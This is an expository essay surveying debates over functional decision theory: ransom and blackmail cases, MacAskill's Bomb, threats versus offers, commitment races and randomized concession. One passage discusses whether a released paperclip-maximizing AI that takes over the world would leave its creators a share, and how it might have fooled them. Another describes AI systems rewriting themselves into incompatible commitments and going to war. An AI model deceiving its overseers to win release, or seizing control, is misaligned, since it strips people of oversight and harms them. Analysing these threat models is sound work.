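Schwarz suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses. This is false but possible, so she can suppose it without contradicting arithmetic. This change would bring FDT close to Gauthier's view about dispositions. But if the kidnapper had questioned her twin, or trusted her because of her mother, her being a different kind of agent wouldn't obviously have changed what he believed.

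The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), arguing that FDT is too vague to give definite advice. In comments on the critique, the AI researcher Abram Demski pointed to logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims without requiring certainty about everything that follows from known facts. This helps with Schwarz's point about probability, but Demski admits that so far the method has produced something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to what FDT needs. He calls the remaining difficulty grave, but thinks causal theorists will have to face it too, because the laws of physics are mathematical. Schwarz would disagree, since on his view a causal theorist who imagines taking one box is imagining a possible world in which her decision function tells her to do so.

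MacAskill worries that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. It is doing the same calculation if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but a different one if they use it as everyone else does. Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) argues that both machines depend on the same underlying function, whatever people take the sign to mean. This is plausible for calculators, but it is much less clear what function a captive shares with a kidnapper who is studying her face.

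A more recent critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), compares two predictors that always agree, one that simulates the agent and one that tests her for a gene. Suppose two kidnappers work together, each using one of these methods, and their driver obeys whichever message reaches him first. Under FDT, whether the captive should pay seems to depend on which message arrived first, although both had the same content. A defender can reply that CDT draws the same sort of distinction. If two switches have always been in the same position but only one is connected to a lamp, there is a reason to flip only that one. The reply is fair if logical dependence is as definite as wiring, which the critics doubt.

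MacAskill also points out that most real predictors go by things like nationality or past behaviour. A real captive might then be in the same position as the teacher whose kidnapper frees all teachers, in which case she should keep the money even under FDT. But Demski suggests that the kidnapper's prediction could depend partly on her decision. Even if he relies mostly on her accent, a slight influence from how she would in fact decide can change her chance of release enough to matter. If the ransom is 1,000, her life is worth 1,000,000, and he would free her 60% of the time when her function returns "pay", then she should pay under FDT if that chance is more than 0.06 percentage points lower when it returns "refuse".

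### Giving the agent different preferences

Schwarz agrees that people who give in to blackmail can do badly, and that evolution might therefore have favoured people who resist. But he thinks a strong sense of pride could give the same protection. A proud man might rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. CDT then recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows about his pride will leave him alone. If Schwarz wanted to design an agent to do well in the real world, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people.

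A captive who dislikes breaking her word enough gets the same sort of help, without needing logical dependence or an unusual theory of choice.

Keeping a promise this way takes a much weaker feeling than resisting a threat. The captive's dislike of breaking her word only has to outweigh a ransom of $1,000. But if a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens damage worth $1,000,000, the proud man has to mind submitting more than he would mind losing $999,000. If the demand is only $1, that figure rises to $999,999.

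Pride is also less selective than FDT. An FDT agent pays an indiscriminate blackmailer, because refusing wouldn't have prevented the threat. A proud agent refuses to pay even this blackmailer, unless his pride makes a very specific exception. Given what he values, he is right to accept ruin, but a designer who only wanted to protect him from ruin would be disappointed. Similarly, a woman who simply hates breaking promises will keep her promise to pay even a kidnapper who chose her because she hates breaking them.

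A preference does have one advantage over the useful dispositions that Parfit discusses, which is that a person who still judges by it has a reason to keep it. Parfit's trustworthy person would be glad to lose her trustworthiness once she was home, because losing it would save her the ransom. But a captive who really hates breaking promises would not want a pill that stopped her caring, since taking it would lead her to break one.

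But this doesn't show that it is rational for the released captive to pay. The 1,000 she loses by paying already accounts for guilt and everything else she cares about, so if she hated breaking her word enough to pay, she would be facing a different problem. In 2022 the commenter who had defended FDT on blackmail similarly argued that someone who repairs a decision theory by changing the agent's values gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, along with any standard for judging decision theories.

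Schwarz thinks CDT is right to recommend keeping the money in the original case. The complaint would be decisive if he were trying to make CDT recommend paying there, but his proposal is about how to build agents that do well, and perhaps about why so many people feel that the captive should pay. In a later exchange he wondered how much of the case for FDT depends on imagining people who care only about things like money or years in prison. Real people care about integrity and about punishing unfairness, and those concerns are hard to put aside when thinking about a kidnapping. If he is right, the feeling that the captive should pay may come from values already counted in the case, which would make it poor evidence for FDT.

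The captive must also already have the preference when the kidnapper judges her, and she can't acquire it in the cell just because it would be useful.

### A guaranteed loss

MacAskill's best-known objection uses a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If a person is certain what situation she is in and how much utility each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this, since expected utility theory is needed only when there is uncertainty. The released captive is certain of both, so she violates the principle if she pays.

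MacAskill describes a case called Bomb to show how bad violating the principle can be. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation took the right box, so the bomb is in the left. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict this person's choices again.

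CDT and EDT recommend taking the right box and paying $100. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death. An agent disposed to take the left box dies only once in a trillion trillion times and otherwise avoids the $100 that she would almost always pay if she were disposed to take the right one. The left box therefore has the higher expected value unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

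MacAskill's description leaves out what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw an empty left box, the predictor never learned what the real person would do on seeing a bomb, and an FDT agent who sees one can safely pay the $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) fixes this by having the predictor ask what the person would do in exactly this situation, bomb included, so that FDT again recommends the left box.

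FDT's recommendation also depends heavily on the error rate. Anyone who found such a note beside a bomb would have good reason to think that the predictor was less reliable than claimed. If the person valued her life at $10,000,000, FDT would recommend paying the $100 as soon as the error rate was above one in 100,000. Nobody has much feeling for the difference between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion trillion, so people's horror at the recommendation to take the left box may partly be a reaction to a predictor who makes mistakes more often. But many people would still refuse to take the left box if they were convinced of the figures, so this can't be the whole explanation.

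Heighn's 2021 defence accepts FDT's recommendation and quotes an analogy from the comments on MacAskill's post, that blaming an FDT agent for burning to death is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that then crashed, when flying was a sensible risk. The comparison isn't quite right, because the person in Bomb sees the bomb before she chooses, while the passengers boarded before they knew about the crash. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that her plane will crash and boards anyway, because she had a policy of boarding and planes hardly ever crash.

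Another reply attacks the principle. Suppose a good predictor offers a woman a bet on a fair coin. If she calls it correctly, she can demand $2, and if she calls it wrongly, she can either pay $1 or back out. The predictor pays up only if it expects that she would have paid after losing. She loses, and nothing else in her life depends on what she does now. Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to back out. But someone who would back out never collects any winnings either, while someone who would pay gains

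½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

on average each time. The principle therefore forbids honouring a favourable bet after losing it, if nobody can enforce the bet.

MacAskill could accept this and say that the woman has no more reason to pay than the captive does, so the example doesn't refute him. But it shows that Guaranteed Payoffs is not a neutral principle that everyone accepts, because anybody who thinks the stranded traveller should pay the driver once they reach the city rejects it.

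Someone can think that Bomb is a serious problem for FDT and still think that it is rational to pay the ransom. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the captive should pay, but the person in Bomb should break a commitment to take the left box. Keeping it would kill her, whereas without it she would have lost only $100.

### Acts and the agents who perform them

MacAskill also suspects that FDT answers a different question from CDT and EDT. Philosophers distinguish between a standard for which acts are right and a procedure for choosing them. In chess, for example, the player who checkmates the other's king wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose. She does better by following rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as standards, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to be asking which procedure would serve an agent best over her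 life. MacAskill thinks the best procedure would be a messy collection of rules of thumb that depended on the world she lived in.

MacAskill proposes using CDT to assess everything, including acts, characters and rules, and calls this global causal decision theory. It would recommend being the sort of person who pays the driver or keeps a promise to a kidnapper, when that has good effects, but it would still count the payment as irrational. He prefers not to call this rational irrationality, because the rational disposition and the irrational act are two different things.

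This lets him agree with FDT's defenders on much. He can advise the captive's parents to bring her up to keep her promises, and be pleased when the kidnapper believes her. But he can't give her a reason to send the money. Demski objects that evaluations of acts, policies and procedures shouldn't conflict in this way, because the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts. Demski also repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's point that CDT and EDT often recommend their own replacement, but this is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Parfit.

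Demski also thinks FDT should maximise expected utility according to the agent's prior. MacAskill replies with the example of someone choosing a sandwich who used to think she preferred avocado to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By her prior, avocado is better, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski responds that the policy with the highest value by her prior is to take whichever one she turns out to like. Demski is right, and the same reasoning applies to Dai's urn. In Bomb, however, the policy with the highest value by the agent's prior is still to take the left box when she sees the bomb.

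Demski uses game theory to explain how updateless agents differ from CDT agents. In a tree of one player's decisions and all the chance events, an updateless agent picks the strategy that does best as judged from the start. CDT also requires the strategy to be best from each point the player might reach, much like Selten's test for threats and promises.

### What omnizoid and Heighn still disagree about

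Heighn and omnizoid disagreed over the same question. omnizoid's *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* grants that FDT may be a fine account of what kind of agent to be, but calls it a terrible account of what it is wise to do. Its example is a being who creates people only if it predicts that they will cut off their own legs once they exist. People who would do so are more likely to exist, and they would rather exist without legs than not at all. But a person who already exists gains nothing by cutting off her legs.

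Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, replies that asking what to do is the same as asking what kind of agent to be. Doing something requires a decision procedure that does it, and having that procedure makes someone the kind of agent who does it. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the act and the procedure are equally good. The captive's procedure got her out of the cell and cost her 1,000, while the act of paying costs her 1,000 and brings her no benefit. To treat them as equivalent, Heighn needs to credit the act with the procedure's earlier effects.

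omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, argues that being rational can make people worse off, since a demon might torture anyone who was very rational. Defenders of FDT can agree about the demon, but his problem is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense and the kidnapper's isn't. So the demon shows that the rational agent isn't always the one who does best, but not that paying the kidnapper is irrational.

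omnizoid also insists that people make decisions only after they exist, when nothing they do can affect whether they were created. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, answers that the predictor ran the person's decision procedure beforehand, so the decision also took place in the predictor's head. On this view, the captive's decision at home and the kidnapper's prediction are one decision that happens twice. On omnizoid's view, he only predicted a decision that she hadn't yet made.

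Stating the cases clearly resolves some of the dispute. If the predictor were perfect, a refuser could never receive a threat, and critics would be objecting to an impossible case. Schwarz and MacAskill avoid this by letting their predictors make rare mistakes. Both sides can also agree that the captive is more likely to get home if she is someone who will pay, that she should commit herself to paying while still in the cell if she can, and that once she is home, paying leaves her 1,000 poorer than refusing.

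One commenter on the debate asked for an explanation, without the word "rational", of what was left of the disagreement. Another suggested that critics of FDT are asking which action would be most useful in the agent's actual situation, while its defenders are asking something closer to which decision procedure is most useful in general and what it would recommend in that situation. For the captive who is already home, the first question concerns only her 1,000, while the second also concerns whether she would have left the cell.

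Other commenters thought that which of the two questions she should act on might depend on what she values. If she cares only about herself as she now is, safe at home, it is hard to see why she should give up money for the sake of captives like her who would have died. An updateless agent's values can't work like this, because they apply to whole histories of the world and don't shift to favour whichever situation it is in. One commenter on MacAskill's post thought this was acceptable for an artificial agent but a problem for human beings, who seem to care especially about the person they happen to be.

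## Telling threats from offers, and who commits first, 2010–2026

Critics and defenders of FDT mostly assumed that a victim can recognise a threat. Many people who have never heard of decision theory also follow some version of "never pay people who threaten you". Anyone who uses this rule has to decide which demands count as threats, whether refusing would discourage the person making them, and what to do if that person has an equally firm rule of their own.

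### The same payoffs with two descriptions

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent harmful threats, concludes that extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure. In its example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but doing so costs her $500. She says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. If he pays, Bob loses $1,000 instead of $10,000 and Alice gains $1,000 instead of losing $500, so both do better than if she presses the button. Similarly, a buyer and seller haggling over a used car would both prefer a range of prices to no sale.

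The usual way to tell threats from offers is to compare the outcomes with a baseline, but the distinction is less clear when people disagree about what the baseline is.

Suppose a child is drowning in a pond. His mother can't swim, and a passing stranger says he will pull the child out for 1,000. Ignoring the trouble of getting wet, the payoffs are:

| | Mother | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| He saves the child for nothing | 0 | 0 |
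| She pays and he saves the child | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| She refuses and he walks away | −1,000,000 | 0 |

Suppose a stranger will rescue a woman's drowning son only if she pays him a modest fee. If the baseline is that strangers walk past, he is offering to make her much better off. If the baseline is that people rescue drowning children, he is threatening to let her son die. The payoffs are the same either way, but a mother who accepts offers and refuses threats would save her son under the first baseline and lose him under the second.

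Once the stranger has named his price, a free rescue is no longer available, so she can't work out which baseline is right by studying her remaining options. Calling his demand blackmail may just be a way of saying that she should refuse. If so, following the rule "don't give in to blackmail" mostly means relying on whatever intuition led her to call it blackmail.

The several ways to choose a baseline all have trouble with some cases. One baseline is what people ought to do, which makes the stranger a threatener. But when firefighters strike, the union and the city can each accuse the other of endangering lives, and they will disagree about what each side ought to have done.

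Another option is to set the baseline at whatever takes the other person the least effort. Blowing up a car takes effort, so leaving it alone is the baseline, and a demand for money not to blow it up is a threat. But if someone who enjoys blowing up cars asks for $10,000 to leave one alone, he would prefer to blow it up, and the owner would still call his demand a threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests asking what the other person would have done if he had only been maximising his own utility, though it admits that the idea of a default is vague. By this test, the man who enjoys explosions is making an offer. The test would give other people a reason to become cruel, so that their threats would count as offers too. A victim could reply that such people became cruel only because they expected to be paid, so the baseline should be what they would have done before they changed. But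 this doesn't help with someone who has always been cruel.

The test does work for a bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying her mortgage. Although this sounds like a threat, the bank would want the house back even if repossession didn't make anyone more willing to pay. An owner who ignored the bank on principle would lose her house without deterring anything.

### Would refusing have deterred this person?

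Under FDT, the mother at the pond has to ask how strangers' behaviour depends on her policy, but she doesn't have to choose a baseline. Suppose that a fraction m of the strangers who would demand money from her would save her son for nothing if they expected her to refuse, and the rest would walk away. If her policy is to pay, she loses 1,000, whereas a policy of refusing loses her (1 − m) × 1,000,000 on average. She should therefore refuse only if m is above 99.9%.

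This is an improvement because she no longer has to settle a moral question before acting. But she still has to work out, in a few seconds, what the stranger would have done if he had expected something different.

The same question explains much of the ordinary difference between threats and offers. People who expect Bob to give in to threats will look for ways to hurt him, while people who expect him to pay fair prices will bring him things he wants to buy. He would like traders to choose him and blackmailers to choose somebody else, and he can want this without a theory about baselines.

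FDT agents are therefore not especially friendly. They pay the driver who rescued them because he wouldn't have rescued someone who would refuse to pay. If somebody fills both of Newcomb's boxes whatever he predicts, an FDT agent takes both. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, an FDT agent defects, because the rock will cooperate anyway.

There is an exception if other players care how she treats rocks. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5. One in ten of her opponents is a rock. The others can predict her, and they cooperate only with people who would cooperate both with them and with the rock. If she exploits rocks, she averages

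(0.1 × 5) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.4

If she cooperates with everyone, she gets 3 every time. With these payoffs, exploiting rocks is worthwhile only if more than half of her opponents are rocks. So how she should treat the opponent in front of her depends on which opponents she could have met.

A kidnapper who frees all his captives, whether or not he believes their promises to pay, is like the cooperating rock. His captive should keep her money unless enough other kidnappers judge people by whether they would pay a kidnapper like him.

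This reasoning also applies to some people's hope that an advanced AI following something like FDT would leave its creators a share of the universe in return for releasing it. Suppose the AI only wants to make paperclips, and it takes over the world after its release. Under FDT, it has a reason to leave them a share only if they could tell whether it would do so and would otherwise have kept it locked up. If they released it on a guess that there was a 50% chance of getting half the universe, they would have released it just as readily if it was going to cheat them, and by cheating it gets twice as many paperclips. People who understood an AI well enough to verify such a promise could probably have built one that treated them well without a bargain.

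This is a strong argument against expecting half the universe, but it is less convincing against expecting a small share. A single star system is about one part in 10^24 of what such an AI could reach, so giving one up would be worthwhile if it raised the AI's chance of release by roughly that much. People who expect the AI to give up nothing reply that it could study its creators and become almost perfectly certain that they had been looking at the wrong thing when they released it, though nobody is in a position to check whether it could.

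### People who behave like falling stones

A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should swerve. Boulders roll down hills whether or not drivers would swerve, so refusing to swerve wouldn't stop them from rolling. The same goes for a charging animal that can't predict what anyone will do.

But if drivers always swerve for boulders, a driver who wants others to swerve for him has a reason to make himself like a boulder. He could do this by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. After that he can't respond to anything, so it seems pointless for the other driver to refuse to swerve.

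A defender of refusing can answer that the man did respond to other drivers when he threw the wheel away. He did it because he expected them to swerve, and he would have kept the wheel if he had expected them to drive straight on. So the driver has to ask why the man became unresponsive as well as whether he is unresponsive now. Similarly, a kidnapper might send a subordinate who has no authority to negotiate, but the kidnapper still chose to send him.

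This answer is sensible, but it makes the test much harder to use. A kidnapper who seizes people regardless of how he expects them to respond may always have been that way, or he may have made himself that way because it is profitable. The captive should treat the second kind as a selective kidnapper, but she has no way of telling which kind she faces.

### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver hasn't already done the same. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care whether someone created their options by behaving badly. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they usually give in to believable threats themselves. Among such agents,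 the first to commit can dictate terms to those who commit later.

Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing first if it commits before learning, or working out, what the other has committed to, regardless of which commits earlier in time. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other.

A game of chicken shows how large this incentive can be. In each cell below, her payoff comes first.

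| | He swerves | He drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **She swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **She drives straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Suppose that two drivers who both look before committing will toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. If only one looks, that driver sees that the other has committed and swerves. Let c be the chance that he commits without looking. Her expected payoffs are:

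Commit without looking: 5(1 − c) − 100c

Look first: 2(1 − c) − c

Committing is better if c is below 1/34, or about 2.9%. If both drivers think the other is this unlikely to commit, both throw out their steering wheels and lose 100 each.

If their beliefs about each other were accurate, this wouldn't have to happen often. In one equilibrium, each driver commits with probability 1/34, and they crash about once in 1,156 meetings. The race is much more dangerous for people who wrongly believe everyone else is cautious.

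In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems that are trying not to be bullied think briefly about game theory, then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They meet many years later and go to war.

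He gives no figures, but an example shows how the two definitions can conflict. Suppose there are 100 units of a resource, and the first system can use all of them but the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 66.7 and the second 33.3. If each has committed to the definition that favours it, together they demand 116.7 units.

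One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit early is also an incentive to commit before thinking of such problems. He says he once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it. People can rarely make unbreakable commitments on a whim, but an AI might be able to by changing its code. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but says the stakes are high enough to deserve more thought.

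### Can updateless agents avoid the race?

An updateless agent acts on the policy that was best before it learned anything about its opponent, but it can still face a race to commit first. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. No real agent can work out all their consequences beforehand, so it has to decide how long to think before making them.

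Defenders of updateless theories reply that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid learning things, because its policy can include gathering information and using it, as in Dai's example of an algorithm that watches balls come out of an urn. They are right, but the agent still has to decide in advance which information should affect its actions. If the driver's policy is to swerve whenever the other driver has committed, the other driver can win by committing. If she ignores his commitments instead, she may crash. Which policy is better depends on her prior beliefs about other drivers, and his own prior may lead him to ignore her commitments too.

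In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni accepts that updateless agents can avoid commitments that overlook basic contingencies. But he says they still have an incentive to limit how far their decisions depend on each other's, so they can still end up making incompatible demands. He also sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to agree on which demands are fair. Even if both sides regret a conflict afterwards, that doesn't show that it was a bad risk for either of them beforehand. DiGiovanni does expect smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part, but he objects that people usually argue for this too confidently.

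Better prediction might not help either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the victim will refuse and leave her alone, or she might equally foresee that he has committed himself to carrying out the threat, and pay. The essay finds no obvious winner, and adds that the worse predictor may even have an advantage, because the better one can see its commitments and has to adjust to them. The human who wrote down 9 in Soares and Fallenstein's number game benefited in this way.

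Greater intelligence solves many problems, but bargaining may not get easier when both sides become smarter. Smarter agents would be better at finding ways to cooperate, but also at finding ways to get a little more than their share.

One response is to allow some commitments to change. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) considers agents who have never thought of some possibility that matters. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its prior to include it and asks which plan would have been best under the revised prior. Suppose a woman resolved never to pay criminals, but had never thought about promises to pay after a release. In the cell, she could ask what she would have resolved if she had thought of them. This seems much more reasonable than dying because of an oversight. But a kidnapper who knows she revises her commitments this way may look for possibilities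 she hasn't considered.

A more optimistic post from 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this sort of influence by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

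### Giving in some of the time

Some defenders of FDT think commitment races happen only because agents respond badly to someone who has committed. They propose that a victim give in often, but not quite often enough to make the threat worthwhile.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of $10, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If she rejects every smaller offer, a proposer gains nothing by making one, but she also gets nothing when a proposer does. She could instead accept a smaller offer with a probability just low enough to leave the proposer with slightly less than $5 on average.

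| Offer to her | He keeps | She accepts with probability just under | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

The proposer still does best by offering $5. If he offers less because of an honest mistake or a different idea of fairness, the two players usually still reach a deal. A simpler rule would be to accept $4 with 40% probability, $3 with 30% probability, and so on. That also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but it wastes the money more often.

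In the game of chicken, tossing a coin gives each driver 2 on average, so the defenders take this as the fair result. Suppose the other driver has committed himself to driving straight. If she swerves with probability p, he gets

5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100

This is less than 2 as long as p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. If she swerves 97% of the time, he averages 1.85 and would have done better to toss the coin. She averages

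(0.97 × −1) + (0.03 × −100) = −3.97

She would lose 100 if she never swerved. Always swerving would cost her only 1, but would give other drivers a reason to commit.

The same calculation works for threats in general. If the threatener gains G when his victim gives in, loses C when he carries out the threat, and would get B without making one, she should give in with a probability below

(B + C) / (G + C)

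If the blackmailer demands 1,000 and her program would cost her and her victim 1,000,000 each, the limit is about 99.9%. A victim who gives in slightly less often than that loses about 2,000 on average if he receives a letter by mistake, while one who always refuses loses 1,000,000. Both policies deter a blackmailer who predicts them accurately, so giving in most of the time is clearly better here.

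This partly answers critics who think it absurd to accept ruin over a small sum. But it works well only because the blackmailer would lose so much by publishing the information. Alice, by contrast, would lose just $500 by pressing her button, so Bob can pay her with a probability of at most one third, and he loses about $7,000 on average if she has really committed. If a threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat and would otherwise have got nothing, the limit is zero and the victim should never pay. Even in the best cases, the random choice is sometimes to refuse, and the victim must then accept ruin he could have avoided for 1,000, which is what the critics object to.

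The victim also needs to know the threatener's payoffs. If she knows nothing about them, defenders of the method tell her to refuse. If she knows only a range, she should use the lowest plausible value of C, which means refusing more often.

They would apply the method even to an opponent who seems completely unresponsive, because otherwise people would have a reason to pretend to be unresponsive. Her response also doesn't depend on when he committed. If everyone knew she would respond this way, nobody would gain by committing before her. But he may have committed when he expected her to follow some other policy, and then she loses 3.97 instead of 1 without having deterred him. She loses much less in such meetings than she would by always refusing, but they can still happen.

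### When the two sides disagree about fairness

The formula contains B, the threatener's payoff without the threat, so the baseline problem comes back. At the pond, a mother who regards the stranger's demand as a threat would set B at zero. He loses nothing by walking away, so she should never pay. If she thinks he is selling a service for which 500 is a fair fee, she should agree to pay 1,000 just under half the time.

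That would be a terrible policy unless strangers could predict it very well. If they foresee it, they ask for 500 and she saves 500. But if a stranger asks for 1,000 anyway, her son drowns about half the time. Let e be the chance of this. The policy is better than always paying 1,000 only if

e × 500,500 + (1 − e) × 500 < 1,000

which means that e must be below 0.1%. A person who can't be that sure of deterring high demands should just pay.

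Players can also lose a lot when they sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose two players in the ultimatum game each believe they deserve $7 of the $10. The proposer offers $3, and the responder, who thinks the proposer should get only $3, accepts with a probability just under 3/7. They lose the whole $10 more than half the time, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. The two AI systems with different definitions of fairness would do better. If a failed deal leaves both with nothing, the second should accept its 33.3 units just under 75% of the time, which is a large improvement on certain war.

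People who play together repeatedly might learn from rejected offers and gradually agree on what is fair. But if one side changes its idea of fairness whenever the other rejects its offers, the other has a reason to insist on an extreme idea. If neither side changes, both keep losing out because they disagree. Nobody has shown how much an agent can learn from rejections without becoming exploitable. The method's defenders also acknowledge that deriving it from a formal decision theory is still an open problem.

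Another approach is to make conflict less harmful without settling what is fair. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes changes to how agents bargain that would leave everyone better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, Bob might make himself care about a worthless token as much as his $10,000, and become just as willing to pay to protect it. If destroying the token costs Alice slightly less than pressing the button, she will threaten the token instead. She is as likely to get her $1,000 as before, and if Bob refuses, he keeps his $10,000.

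This doesn't require Alice and Bob to agree about fairness, but they could still fail to adopt it. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might make commitments that rule out such changes. Alice might also demand more once she knows a failed threat will do so little damage, and Bob would then have been better off not changing his preferences.

### Promising to pay half the time

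A captive who promises to pay after her release could use chance in a similar way. She wants the promise to be worth enough that the kidnapper will free her, but not so much that he would have kidnapped her to get it.

Suppose the kidnapping costs the kidnapper 500 in time and risk. Freeing the victim costs him another 200, because she might describe him to the police, and leaving her to die costs him nothing more. He demands 1,000, which she will pay with probability p once she is home. Once he has her, he does better by freeing her if 1,000p is more than 200, so p must be above 20%. The whole plan benefits him only if 1,000p is more than 700, so p must be above 70%. If p is between 20% and 70%, a kidnapper who chooses victims by what they will pay won't kidnap her, but one who took her for some other reason will free her.

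Paying half the time therefore does better in this example than always keeping the promise or always breaking it. She also needs to lower the probability if he demands more, as the responder does in the ultimatum game. If he demands 2,000, she should pay a quarter of the time, so that the promise is still worth 500 to him.

Choosing at random is much less dangerous here than in chicken, where the driver crashes if she randomly chooses to go straight. If the captive randomly chooses not to pay, she keeps her money and nobody gets hurt, since the kidnapper has already let her go.

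But she has to know his costs fairly well. Once she is captive, paying half the time instead of always saves her 500 on average, but it isn't worth it to her if it raises the chance that he leaves her to die by more than about one in 2,000. A real captive would probably do better to promise the full amount and mean it, unless she was confident that the lower chance of payment would keep many kidnappers from taking her.

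Choosing a probability also doesn't give her a new reason to pay. Under CDT and EDT, she should still keep the money once she is home, without tossing a coin. If she follows FDT, she tosses one for the same reason she would otherwise have paid in full.

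## Why an agent that never precommitted might be bound, 2021–2026

A captive who never decided anything in advance is the hardest to persuade to pay. One example is the woman whom the kidnapper found unconscious and drove home because of what he read in her diary. She promised him nothing, and she first thinks about a ransom when she finds his bank details on her table. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* has a similar example, in which somebody switches on an artificial agent and immediately blackmails it, before it has time to rewrite or bind itself.

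Nearly everyone agrees that both agents would have benefited from binding themselves beforehand. But they didn't, and Gauthier's test and McClennen's resolute choice don't apply to them because they have no plan to carry out. Updateless theories and FDT imply that they should act as if they had a plan, and they can reasonably ask why.

### Writing on a distant whiteboard

One possible answer is that the agent's choice still influences the prediction, even though it can't cause it. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) defends this kind of influence with a prisoner's dilemma between two AI systems. They are exact, deterministic copies in rooms far apart, and they receive identical inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Whatever one does, the other does too, so Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to follow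 CDT and take the thousand. He calls this influence acausal control, and finds it very strange.

He also imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money. The opaque box turns out to be full whenever he takes only that box and empty whenever he takes both. After enough practice, he would feel that he was choosing what the predictor had put in the box, and he would take one box when playing for real money.

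The captive can't practise in this way. If the kidnapper judges her accurately, she gets home only in rehearsals where she would pay, so she never gets to try refusing there. She also already knows that the kidnapper released her, while neither AI system knows what its copy did. Carlsmith's example makes it plausible that people can influence things they don't cause, but it doesn't show that they can still do so once they know how those things turned out.

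*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* describes three ways to make sense of FDT's advice to someone in this position. The choice might benefit people in other branches of reality, it might make the present situation impossible, or the person choosing might be the computation that the predictor consulted.

### Other branches of reality

Suppose that reality has 10,000 branches, each containing a version of the man whose blackmailer has a program that will ruin him. She demands 1,000, ruin would cost him 1,000,000, and she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay in 0.09% of cases. If all the versions would pay, they all receive the letter and lose 10 million between them. If they would all refuse, only nine receive it, and those nine lose 9 million between them. Each of the nine loses 999,000 more by refusing than he would by paying, but the other 9,991 receive no letter and save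 1,000 each.

To find this convincing, he has to believe that the other branches exist and that his decision determines what the other versions of him would do. He also has to care about their losses as much as his own. If the other branches don't exist, he has ruined himself without helping anyone.

He could say that he cares about these other versions whether or not they exist. The essay dismisses this as a formal trick, because people care only about things that, on some level, they think are real. That claim is slightly overstated, since people brood over accidents they narrowly avoided. But few would pay 999,000 to make such an accident less bad.

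In a comment on the essay, Dai says that appealing to other branches fits well with ignoring ordinary evidence, because if every possible world exists, an agent has no obvious reason to stop caring about the ones it isn't in. The appeal fits much less well with ignoring mathematical evidence. Suppose that Omega, the predictor in Nesov's mugging, uses a digit of π instead of a coin. The digit is even, so Omega asks a man for $100. It would have given him $10,000 if the digit had been odd and it had predicted that he would pay if it was even. The digit is even in every branch, so his payment doesn't help anyone in any of them. Carlsmith uses mathematical facts in one of his examples to make appealing to other branches harder.

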